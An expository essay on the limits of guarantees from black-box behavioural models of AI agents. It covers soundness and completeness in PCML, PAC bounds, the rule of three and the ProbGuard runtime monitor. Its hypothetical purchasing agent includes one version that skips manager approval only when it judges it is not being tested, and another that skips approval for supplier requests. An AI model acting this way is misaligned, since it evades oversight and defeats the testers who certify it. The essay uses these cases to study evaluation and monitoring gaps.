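# What guarantees a behavioural model of an opaque AI system can and cannot carry

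## What a behavioural model is and what its makers promise

A behavioural model of an AI system describes what the system does, based only on its responses and not on its internals. It may be a state diagram, a table of tasks with their success rates, or a Markov chain, which is a state diagram with a probability on each arrow. Its builders give the system tasks, record what it does, and condense the record into a form that a person can read or a program can analyse.

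Many of these models come with guarantees. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, prove soundness, completeness and convergence for theirs. Roughly, this means that the model predicts nothing the system cannot do, omits nothing the system does, and approaches the truth as data accumulate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead bound the error in their model's estimate of the probability of staying safe, with the margin and confidence level both fixed in advance. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, promise less. When all goes well, their procedure ends with a report that it found no evidence of a violation. No approach seems to offer every desirable property at once. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward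 Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models (LLMs). They found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirement while still letting the agent get its work done.

### Why describe a system from outside

The most obvious reason to model a system's behaviour is a lack of access to its internals. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of software-controlled physical systems, sorts learning methods by the access they require. White-box methods require the system's internals, grey-box methods require some of them, and black-box methods use only observable inputs and outputs. A company that rents a language model over the internet usually has only black-box access. Closer access requires a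 special arrangement, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on site in a secure environment, following set protocols.

Even someone with access to the weights, the numbers set during training, could not read them as a list of rules for what the agent will do next. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) set out to model an agent that ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion such parameters. They consider it practically infeasible to write a model of such an agent by hand.

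A behavioural model would also be useful even if the weights were legible. Users want to know what the whole system achieves, given how it plans and the mistakes it makes, and they cannot learn this from a description of its elementary moves. Bramblett and colleagues note that a model of a household robot's individual movements does not show whether it can clean the kitchen. Their experiments produced the kind of information a user would want. One agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini and tested in a small grid world with doors and keys, fetched a blue key from the south-west quarter of the grid in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west quarter, but failed when it started near the key.

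*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) illustrates the limits of a single success rate with a refund agent that completes 72% of its benchmark tasks at the first attempt. Its owners want to know how reliable it would become if it were allowed more steps or given a fallback search tool. The 72% figure does not help them predict this, but a model of how runs unfold might.

### From a trace to a model

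In this research, the *subject* is the AI system under study. A *query* is an input or task that someone gives the subject to learn about it, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in one run.

ATLAS examines HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. On one machine, a misconfigured setting let an ordinary user run any command as administrator. In one four-step trace, the agent listed its privileges, found the flaw, and ended with an administrator's shell. An analyst who reads this trace can see that the attack worked and why. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that the analyst can't tell from it whether the attack always works, which observations steer the agent, or why the agent ran an unnecessary identity check when it already had the information it needed to finish.

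The team needed more traces and a way to compare them. Raw traces hardly ever match, since the commands and screen output differ from run to run. An *abstraction* is the rule that maps detailed situations to the few *states* in the behavioural model. In ATLAS, a language model gave each command and its result a category label such as "exploitable privileges discovered". The team relabelled 20 traces and passed them to Alergia, an algorithm that arranges traces in a tree and merges branches with similar continuations. This produced a Markov chain. According to this chain, once the agent had seen the flaw, it exploited it immediately in 30% of cases and did something else first in the other 70%.

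So the model gives a frequency, which the single trace could not. The team concedes that the model does not explain the superfluous check. It also does not show that the attack always works, since the observed paths all ended in success but came from only 20 runs.

Other builders choose the abstraction by hand. Wang and colleagues ask domain experts for a list of yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. With n such facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and the model cannot express anything the experts leave off the list. The transition probabilities come from counting recorded moves between states. In their household example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%.

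A *property* is a statement that every run should satisfy. Dantas and colleagues mention the rule that authentication must come before data access. The basic property in ProbGuard is that no run reaches a state experts have marked unsafe.

### A purchasing agent in four versions

An invented example makes the guarantees easier to compare. A company uses an AI agent to handle purchase requests. Employees send 99% of the requests and outside suppliers send 1%. The agent should review each request, get a manager's approval, and then pay. The property is "no payment without approval".

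A simple abstraction need only record whether a request has been reviewed, approved and paid. These three yes-or-no facts give eight states, and the two in which the agent has paid without approval are unsafe. An agent that pays first and asks for approval afterwards also violates the property, because it passes through an unsafe state. The abstraction doesn't record who sent the request. Adding the sender would double the number of states, and a modeller who saw no reason to expect it to change the agent's behaviour might well leave it out.

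The agent comes in four versions:

- Version A always obtains approval before it pays.
- Version B does the same until an update to its software, and afterwards sometimes pays without approval.
- Version C obtains approval for colleagues' requests and skips it for requests from outside.
- Version D skips approval only when it judges that it is not being tested.

Suppose that a tester sends 20 requests, as many as the ATLAS team had runs per machine. All 20 happen to come from colleagues, the update to B has not happened yet, and D recognises the test server by its features. Each version then reviews, obtains approval and pays all 20 times, so the four records are identical. Any procedure that works from the record alone must therefore return the same model and the same certificate for A as for D (or, if it uses random choices, the same odds of each).

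If the tester draws 20 requests at random from the company's real mix, the chance that none comes from outside is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 100 requests it is 37%, and with 300 it is 5%. More testing, or a single deliberate request from a supplier's address, exposes C. Neither exposes B before its update or D while it recognises the tests.

In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) base a proof on the same kind of confusion. Their "combination lock" machine jams only after one exact sequence of inputs. Until the tester happens to enter that sequence, the record looks just like that of a machine that never jams.

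### Three ways to argue from behaviour

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant asked what a program can learn from examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution and from an oracle that correctly answers whether a given case fits the concept. The aim is a rule that, with high probability over the sample, errs on only a small share of cases from that same distribution. Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds ten kinds, his bound implies that about 2,900 random draws are enough to be 99% sure of having seen the kinds that make up all but 1% of the urn, no matter how common each kind is. But the missing 1% may contain the only kind that anyone worries about, which for a buyer of the purchasing agent could be the supplier requests. The argument also assumes that the urn's contents do not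 change and that a marble's colour does not depend on who is looking.

Model checking began with systems whose design the engineers already had. An algorithm goes through every possible run of a formal model and either confirms the property or produces a run that breaks it. Peled and colleagues extended this to systems of unknown structure by learning the model from experiments. In the current version of this loop, as Pellen and colleagues describe it, a learner sends queries to the system and proposes a state diagram, and the model checker searches the diagram for a violation. If it finds one, the learner replays the offending inputs on the real system. If the system misbehaves as predicted, the team has found a bug; otherwise, the learner corrects the diagram. If the checker finds no violation, a tester compares the diagram's predictions with the system's actual responses until a test fails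 or the tests run out. For the purchasing agent and the 20-request record, the loop would settle on a diagram that runs from request to review to approval to payment, and the property would hold on it. Pellen and colleagues say that nobody can be sure of such a diagram without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states. They treat the method mainly as a fast way to find bugs.

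A safety case is an argument that starts from a claim, such as that the purchasing agent is safe enough for orders below a certain sum, and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes such cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and calls them an "aspirational north star", since the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match for AI models. A behavioural model can be one piece of evidence among several. The company might add that its bank rejects any payment without a manager's signature, which would matter more than any number of tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026 similarly combines sandboxed environments and monitoring with tests of the model's alignment, on a larger scale.

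### Fit to the record, to the tested system, and to the system in use

Take the model that all four versions would earn from the 20 requests: "review, approval, payment, every time". One can ask whether it fits the record. One can ask whether it fits the system as tested, meaning every response the subject would give under the test conditions, including responses to requests that nobody sent. And one can ask whether it fits the system in use, on the real requests, after the updates, with real money at stake. The answers come apart:

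| Version | Fits the record? | Fits the system as tested? | Fits the system in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Only until the update |
| C | Yes | No, it is wrong about outside requests | No |
| D | Yes | Yes, while D recognises the tests | No |

Published guarantees may concern fit to the record, fit to the tested system or later use, and their wording does not always make clear which. Bramblett and colleagues distinguish the transitions they observed from all the transitions possible under the agent's true model, where a transition is a starting state, a task and the resulting state. Their method returns a model that is sound and complete with respect to the observed transitions, which is fit to the record. Convergence concerns the full set, and it requires that the chosen vocabulary can express the agent's true behaviour and that the number of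 samples grows without limit. To measure accuracy in practice, they ran a thousand fresh episodes with the same agent, environment and abstraction. This test gives good evidence of fit to the tested system, but it applies to later use only if the agent keeps responding as it did in those episodes.

Testing a model on held-out data has the same limits. Tran-Truong and Le fitted their chains to half of the traces from seven controlled set-ups and checked them against the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps never differed by more than 0.053. This check catches a model that has merely memorised its sample, but version D would pass it easily, because both halves of D's traces would come from tests.

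ProbGuard is meant for the last column, since it watches agents while they work and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe drops too low. Wang and colleagues stress that it makes no assumption about how the agent selects its actions, but it does assume that one fixed set of transition probabilities describes the resulting behaviour. ProbGuard estimates those probabilities from traces collected before deployment and does not update them afterwards. If the company were running version B, the monitor would therefore still be computing the risk of an agent that the company no longer runs.

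## Soundness and completeness

Bramblett and colleagues call a model sound and complete with respect to the observed transitions. An engineer trained in program verification may take each word to mean almost what the other means here. This mistake matters to anyone who wants to know whether the purchasing agent can pay without approval, because only one of the two guarantees helps answer that question.

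### The same words in three fields

In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only valid statements (those true under every interpretation) and complete if it can prove all of them.

In program verification, a tool that checks programs for a property is sound if every program it passes has the property, and complete if it passes every program that has it. Such tools usually examine a simplified model instead of the program itself. For a property such as "no payment without approval", the tool is sound if the model includes everything the program can do. Engineers call such a model a sound abstraction. The model may also include things the program cannot do, which can cause false alarms. These make the tool incomplete but not unsound.

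Researchers who learn models of an agent's capabilities apply "sound" and "complete" to the transitions a model allows. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) defines a model M as sound with respect to another model M′ if T(M) ⊆ T(M′), and complete if T(M) ⊇ T(M′), where T(M) is the set of all transitions that M allows. When M′ is the agent's true model, a sound model contains only transitions the agent can make, and a complete model contains all of them.

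All of these fields use "sound" to mean that what someone asserts is true, but the assertions differ between fields. Someone who puts a transition into a capability model asserts that the agent can make it. Someone who verifies a program relies on what is missing from the model. If no run in the model reaches an unapproved payment, they conclude that the program never makes one. So a verifier's sound abstraction is a complete model in Aineto and Scala's sense. Completeness in verification doesn't quite correspond to Aineto and Scala's soundness, because it concerns the tool's verdicts. A model with a few impossible transitions can still give the right verdict on a property, as long as none of them leads to a violation.

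An *over-approximation* is a model that allows everything the subject can do, and perhaps more. An *under-approximation* allows only what the subject can do, but may leave some of it out.

| Model of the subject | In capability-model learning | In verification, for "this never happens" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-approximation | Complete | Sound, but may raise false alarms |
| Under-approximation | Sound | Not sound in general, though every alarm is real |

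A model that is only sound or only complete can be too crude to be useful. Aineto and Scala point out that a model in which no action is ever possible is sound. By the same reasoning, a model that allows everything is complete.

### Which approximation a safety claim needs

Showing that an agent never pays without approval requires an over-approximation, which is a model that allows everything the agent can do. If no path in that model leads to an unapproved payment, the agent cannot make one. An under-approximation contains only behaviour the agent is capable of, but may leave some out. It cannot support the claim, because it may leave out a path to an unapproved payment. It is suited to claims of ability, since a model can show that an agent can break into a server by containing just one route the agent can actually take.

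Aineto and Scala describe the same trade-off for someone who uses the model to make plans. They assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. Plans from a sound model then always work, but the planner will miss many good ones. Plans from a complete model often fail, but whenever the true model has a plan for some goal, the complete model has one too. A safety reviewer can therefore treat an unsafe state as the goal, and if the complete model has no plan that reaches it, there is none in the true model either.

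### How PCML builds its two models

Bramblett and colleagues' algorithm, PCML, grew out of two earlier methods. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) studied agents whose actions have fixed results. They gave an agent random tasks in a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* and described the game states in words a user would know. They treated each change in that description, such as the monster being defeated, as a candidate capability. To learn when the agent could exercise a capability, they asked it to pass through chosen sequences of states.

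Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, allowed for chance. In their example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. Their method, QACE, takes one fact at a time and compares three candidate models, in which a given capability requires the fact to be true, requires it to be false, or does not depend on it. It then looks for an instruction on which two of the candidates make incompatible predictions, and the agent's response eliminates at least one. QACE needs the agent to reveal the names of its capabilities. PCML discovers the capabilities itself, and it can also represent conditions with alternatives ("if this or that holds"). It works as follows:

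1. The abstraction turns each state into a list of facts in the user's vocabulary. In the grid world where GPT-4.1-mini fetched keys, it kept only the quarter of the grid that the agent or the key was in.
2. A random walk in a simulator produces a first set of traces. Whenever the facts change from one step to the next, PCML adds that change to its list of things the agent might be able to bring about.
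3. The agent tries to bring them about. PCML stores each result as a transition (s, c, s′), where c is the capability. The stored transitions form the dataset D.
4. From D, PCML builds two models. The pessimistic model allows only the transitions in D. The optimistic model adds transitions that D does not rule out, in situations where the agent has not yet tried the capability.
5. PCML searches for a sequence of capabilities on which the two models disagree, has the agent carry it out 25 times, adds the results to D and rebuilds both models. It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row bring nothing new.

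The fifth step uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and focuses mostly on the promising ones. A sequence scores well if the two models predict very different distributions of outcomes for it. The PCML-E variant calculates these distributions exactly, while PCML-S estimates them from samples. The best outcome for the tester is to reach a state that only one of the models allows, because this refutes the other model.

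Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, also keep two models, one cautious and one optimistic, for planning problems that involve quantities. In both this method and PCML, the labels refer to assumptions about what an agent can achieve. PCML's pessimistic model is an under-approximation, so a reviewer who worries about harm should not choose it because of its name. Bramblett and colleagues return it as PCML's output and describe it as the safer model for unseen states. That is reasonable for a user who wants to avoid relying on untested abilities, but it doesn't help one who wants to know what else the agent might do.

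### What the theorems require

The formal claims rest on two definitions. Under Definition 4, a model is sound with respect to D if every transition to which it assigns nonzero probability is in D. Under Definition 5, it is complete with respect to D if it assigns nonzero probability to every transition in D. The 2023 definitions in Verma and colleagues' QACE paper have the same form, but use the agent's true model in place of D. This is a large change because a tester can check the newer conditions against a file of recorded transitions without knowing anything else about the agent, and a lookup table of those transitions satisfies both.

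Theorem 1 contains a slip in the version of 18 December 2025. As worded, the optimistic model is sound with respect to D, and the pessimistic model is both sound and complete. The optimistic model is meant to allow transitions that are not in D, which Definition 4 forbids for a sound model. The word for the optimistic model should be "complete", which is what the appendix proves. This also matches the main text, where the two models are the lower and upper bounds among all models complete with respect to D. The pessimistic model allows exactly the recorded transitions, and the optimistic model allows those and possibly others.

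By Theorem 2, if the given vocabulary can express the agent's true model, then some finite set of additional transitions would bring the behavioural model into agreement with it. The set is finite because a finite vocabulary yields finitely many states and capabilities. Finitely many can still be far too many, since thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion states. The theorem does not bound the effort needed to find the missing transitions.

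Theorem 3 has two conditions. The vocabulary must be able to express the true model, and the tester must have already sampled every possible effect of each capability in each state. If both conditions hold and the two models agree, both match the true model on which transitions are possible. (A separate theorem covers the probabilities, in the limit of unlimited samples.) Read literally, the second condition nearly contains the conclusion, since a tester who has seen every effect in every state already knows which transitions are possible. The proof seems to rely on a weaker condition, that the tester has seen all of a capability's outcomes wherever the agent has tried it. This allows for untried situations, which agreement between the models then rules out.

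Even the milder condition is hard to meet. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring and each run of a query gives it one opportunity, it will be absent from all 25 runs about 78% of the time. PCML derives the effects in both models from the observed transitions, so an outcome that is never observed is in neither model. The pessimistic model under-approximates the tested agent, because everything in it happened. A safety claim needs an over-approximation of the agent. The optimistic model over-approximates the recorded behaviour, but it over-approximates the agent only if no rare outcome is missing from the record.

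According to Theorem 5, any model that is complete with respect to D also equals the true model if the vocabulary suffices and the pessimistic and optimistic models agree. The proof assumes that D already contains every possible transition, but the theorem's statement omits this sampling condition, and the theorem fails without it. For example, if the agent has tried every capability in every state, but one capability has a rare failure that has not yet occurred, the pessimistic and optimistic models agree and are both wrong. "Any model" also needs a restriction, because a model that allows everything counts as complete under Definition 5. Bramblett and colleagues presumably mean models that lie between the pessimistic and optimistic ones.

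### What the experiments found

The experiments covered several kinds of agent. GPT-4.1-mini acted in the MiniGrid grid world, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the skills that a simulated SayCan-type robot used to move blocks and a cup around a table. A reinforcement-learning agent played the cooking game Overcooked. LAO*, a conventional planning algorithm, worked on several standard puzzles, and a small vision-language model stacked blocks from pictures. Bramblett and colleagues ran the learning process ten times per problem, except for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked, which got five runs each.

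They compared PCML with random exploration, which built its model the same way but chose its sequences of 30 capabilities at random. They scored each model by its sampled variational distance from the agent. For each transition that occurred in the agent's test runs or in the model's simulation of them, they took the difference between its frequency in the runs and its frequency in the simulation, given the same starting state and capability. They then averaged these differences, so a perfect match scores zero.

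| Agent | Variant | Reduction in distance relative to random exploration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini in MiniGrid | PCML-S | About 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B in SayCan | PCML-S | About 20% |
| Reinforcement-learning agent in Overcooked | PCML-E | 60% |

The gain was smaller in SayCan because the robot behaved so erratically that the learner gained little more from well-chosen queries than from random ones. On a block-stacking puzzle, random exploration looked competitive at first but eventually needed 19 times as many capability executions to reach the same accuracy. In a puzzle about first responders, some transitions could be reached only through particular sequences. PCML found these sequences consistently, but random exploration did not.

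These are good results for a method of choosing tests, but they are weaker evidence about safety because the measure is an average. If the agent does something 1% of the time and the model gives it zero probability, the error on that transition is only 0.01, and averaging dilutes it further. Before the evaluation, Bramblett and colleagues also removed rules that failed to achieve their intended effect and capabilities that they had never seen succeed. This makes sense for a study of what agents can do, but a safety reviewer would want the failures included.

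The capability gaps are the most useful part for an ordinary user. The MiniGrid agent reached the north-west quarter only 10% of the time, and tended to pick up a key and open a door that it did not need. When asked to put the green block on the yellow one, the SayCan robot succeeded in about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%. Its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. Both language models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so these failures may not occur in newer agents. An earlier version of PCML tried to generalise across similar objects and places, but its accuracy was poor. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters but not from others with the same connections, and a general rule would hide that irregularity.

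### A thousand requests from colleagues

Suppose the company runs PCML on version C of the purchasing agent, which skips approval for outside requests. The testers record 1,000 requests, all sent from staff accounts. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would almost certainly have included one from a supplier, but a test team may well use only the accounts it has.

With the simple vocabulary of reviewed, approved and paid, the pessimistic model contains three transitions: received to reviewed, reviewed to approved, and approved to paid. It is sound and complete with respect to all 1,000 requests, but it contains no information about what happens to a request from outside. More queries of the same kind would not help, because PCML directs its queries to situations where its pessimistic and optimistic models disagree. The agent has handled a reviewed request a thousand times, so that situation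 no longer counts as untried, and the optimistic model adds nothing to the pessimistic one there.

Adding the sender to the vocabulary would let PCML catch version C, provided that the simulator can produce a supplier's request. A reviewed request from outside becomes a separate state, which the agent has never been in. The pessimistic model allows no transition from that state and the optimistic model does, so PCML would test it. The smaller vocabulary cannot express C's rule, so it does not meet the expressibility condition of Theorems 2, 3 and 5.

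*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* shows that black-box tests on some tasks cannot in general certify that a rule-like capability, such as "no payment without approval", holds in the worst case across the whole family of tasks, even if the evaluator knows that the system is a Boolean circuit of limited size. This result applies well beyond PCML. For performance that varies by chance across several environments, the paper derives conditions under which certification is possible and the number of tests required.

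### "Safe" and "approximately complete"

Some researchers prove guarantees about the true model under stronger assumptions. Aineto and Scala's learner keeps track of every model that fits the data. If actions have fixed results, the observations contain no errors and the true model has the assumed format, then the true model must be among those that remain. The transitions allowed by all the remaining models form a sound model of the real agent, and those allowed by at least one of them form a complete model. If no model fits the data, at least one of the assumptions was false.

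Safe action-model learning concentrates on soundness. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) learn a cautious model from successfully executed plans. The learner first assumes that every action requires every possible fact to hold and changes nothing. Each time it observes an action, it removes the requirements for that action that did not hold at the time and adds the effects that appeared. Any plan made with the resulting model will work, but the planner may fail to find plans for some solvable problems. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the approach to actions whose effects depend on the situation.

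This caution can require a lot of data. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) presents a learner for problems with quantities that treats an action as never usable until it has enough independent observations, and an improved version that can work with one. A cautious learner can also need little data if it applies what it observes about one object to others of the same type. The learner in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) does this, and it recovered the real model in all twelve benchmark domains from at most two traces each.

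Given the 1,000 staff requests and a vocabulary that includes senders, a safe learner would conclude that payment requires an approved request *from a colleague*, since that held every time. A company that used this model to plan its own payments would never plan one to a supplier. But the guarantee covers only plans that people make with the model. Version C chooses its own actions, so the learned requirement doesn't stop it from paying a supplier's request.

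Randomness weakens even the guarantee for plans. In a deterministic world, observing an action once without an effect proves that the action does not have that effect. Juba and Stern (2022) explain in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* that this inference fails when effects occur by chance, which makes strict safety impossible. They instead give intervals for the probability of each effect. If an effect has not appeared in N opportunities, its interval runs from 0 to ln(1/δ)/N, where δ is the accepted risk that the interval is wrong. For N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the upper end is about 0.3%. This interval reflects uncertainty that PCML's estimate of zero omits, but it would still be wrong about version C, which pays without approval on 1% of real requests. The interval holds only for the process that generated the data, and here that process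 left out the suppliers.

*Action Model Learning Guarantees* (Juba, 2024) considers how such methods could be used to assess black-box agents. In that setting, the completeness guarantee is that, with high probability over the training traces, the chance that a future episode contains behaviour missing from the model is at most ε. This comes close to what a safety reviewer needs. The guarantee requires that future episodes come from the same distribution as the training traces, that an action model of the assumed kind can describe the agent faithfully, and that somebody has labelled each transition with the action that produced it. Juba regards the labelling requirement as a severe restriction, because without labels the learner can only memorise the states it has seen.

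*Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) relaxes a different assumption. Juba and Stern required an action's effects to occur independently of one another, whereas Deng and Juba allow bundles of effects to occur together, as long as each action has only a few possible bundles. Their model is "safe" in that it permits an action only in states where the model describes the consequences accurately. This is stronger than PCML's soundness, which a model can satisfy while omitting a rare bad outcome. "Approximately complete" means that if the example traces achieve goals drawn from some distribution, then with high probability the learned model contains plans that achieve goals from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore covers the usual work but not everything the agent might do. A model of the purchasing agent could meet it without including any unapproved payments,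 because no employee's order depends on one.

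## PAC guarantees and the distribution they refer to

Deng and Juba's guarantee holds with high probability, and only for goals drawn from the same distribution as the examples. Both qualifications go back to Valiant's definition of learning, and most statistical claims about AI systems depend on some version of them.

### The definition, clause by clause

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the modern definition of PAC learnability. A class of rules H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) that meet the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D over inputs, and every labelling function f that at least one rule in H reproduces without error. When the algorithm receives at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D, labelled by f, it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that disagrees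 with f on at most a share ε of D.

Valiant's 1984 version has a single parameter h, which sets both the allowed error and the allowed chance of a bad sample at 1/h. The guarantee is also one-sided, because the learned rule must never answer yes on any input where the right answer is no, and the error allowance covers only the yes cases it misses. If "yes" means "safe", a safety reviewer would want this guarantee. Valiant could require it because the rules were simple logical formulas and, for some of them, an oracle truthfully answered the learner's questions.

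Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, apply this version to safety. A Mealy machine is a state diagram that returns an output for each input. Their learner collects input sequences that ended safely, then queries the machine to find out which inputs in each sequence matter. They state that they assume the answers to these queries are correct and all sequences are equally likely. In their example, a coffee machine with four inputs, the learner found 272 safe sequences among the 1,024 that are five steps long. A thousand samples gave a confidence of only 45%, although testing all 1,024 sequences would have identified every safe one. Because h sets both the confidence and the allowed error, the bound would also let the learner miss up to 55% of the safe sequences.

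Each clause of the definition is an assumption, and the purchasing agent can violate several of them. The target f has to stay the same, so version B no longer qualifies once its update arrives. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the chance of failure varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest.

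Some rule in H also has to match f, a premise that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call realizability. It resembles the expressibility condition in PCML's theorems, and version C breaks it too if the rules in H do not mention the sender. (A more general theory, agnostic PAC learning, drops this premise and aims only for a rule about as good as the best one in H.)

The examples must be independent, so twenty copies of one request with the names changed do not count as twenty examples. Their labels must be correct, although later results allow a fraction of them to be wrong, even if they were chosen maliciously.

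The definition covers every distribution D, so nobody needs to know what D looks like, which is a considerable strength. But it also assumes that the examples and the errors counted towards ε come from the same D, and this premise is the easiest to overlook. Valiant accepted that learner and teacher therefore need to agree only on natural inputs, and that what they do with unnatural ones "is irrelevant". This seems harmless in Valiant's example of a robot teaching other robots to recognise elephants, but for an agent that handles money, an unnatural input may be an attempt at fraud.

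### What a clean test record proves

A tester who wants to check one fixed rule, such as "no payment without approval", needs only a small part of this theory. Let p be the probability that the agent breaks the rule on a request from D. The probability that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ. So after n clean tests the tester can state, with confidence 1 − δ, the same limit that Juba and Stern put on an effect that has never appeared:

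p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The confidence level 1 − δ applies to the test procedure. An agent whose failure rate exceeds the limit has a probability below δ of passing. This doesn't mean that an agent that passes meets the limit with probability 1 − δ, because that also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the agent exceeded the limit.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, and doctors know the result as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a series of n operations without a certain complication is compatible with a risk as high as 3/n. For the purchasing agent, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate of at most 0.1%. A limit of one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean tests. At one cent each, they would cost 30 million dollars, and someone would have to judge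 every outcome. Butler and Finelli made the same point about aircraft. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies in real time will wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

A model builder needs more data than a tester, because the builder chooses a rule after seeing the data and one of the many candidates may fit by luck. For a finite class H that contains a correct rule, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. With the eight states of the simple purchasing model, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for predicting whether a payment comes next. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the builder needs about 8,500 examples where the tester needed 3,000. Adding the sender raises the number of rules to 65,536 and the number of examples to about 14,100. Without any limit on the class, a "rule" could simply memorise the sample, and *Understanding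 Machine Learning* contains an example in which such a rule makes no errors on its data and is wrong half the time elsewhere. (Automata learners use similar bounds when they replace the question of whether their diagram is right with random tests.)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean result, one with no failures, should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a clean result shifts the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of about 14 in favour of the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur also audits eight test suites and concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small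 for rare, catastrophic ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, likewise find that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

Adding more random prompts is an inefficient remedy. Kaur calculates that a skilled attack campaign that fails to break a system can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts, if the campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. These figures are illustrative, and a tester would need experience with systems of known quality to obtain real ones.

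### What ε leaves out

A company that accepts a failure rate of up to 2% needs 150 clean tests. Version C, which fails on 1% of real requests, has a 22% chance of passing them all. Its certificate would then be true, even though C would still pay every supplier's request without approval.

A forgetful agent that skips approval at random on one request in a hundred has the same p as C. If the company handles 50,000 requests a year, each agent makes about 500 unapproved payments. The forgetful agent's failures are scattered over ordinary orders, but C's all occur on outside requests, and a fraudster who discovers this can send more of them. C's failure rate then rises with the share of outside requests, although the agent has not changed. Also, p gives a ten-dollar order the same weight as a million-dollar one.

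All this assumes that the tester sampled from the real mix of requests. If the 3,000 test requests came only from staff accounts, the 0.1% limit applies only to staff requests, and C's failure rate in use is ten times that limit. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. Here the distance is 1%, the suppliers' share of requests, so a tester who knew about the suppliers could have claimed a limit of 1.1%. Inspecting a random sample of live requests would avoid the problem.

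Test and use can also differ in how people run the system. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small trained components, called blocks, that run in loops and answer questions about chains of statements. One block answered correctly on all 3,000 random test contexts when the testers let it run until it settled. In use, the answer is read after a fixed number of loops, and at that point the block was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The rule of three would have put its failure rate at no more than 0.1%, which was a sound estimate only for letting the block run until it settled.

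### Average performance in many environments

A company with a hundred offices may want to know the agent's failure rate in each one, since each office has its own mix of requests. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study how many tests this takes. Their evaluator estimates the average loss in each of m environments, where a loss is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates must be within α of the true averages.

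In the worst case, the evaluator can do little better than test each environment separately. To prove this, Wu and colleagues give each environment its own single input, which the model answers by tossing a slightly biased coin. Results from one environment contain no information about the others. Finding out which way one coin leans takes on the order of 1/α² tosses, so testing all m environments takes on the order of m/α².

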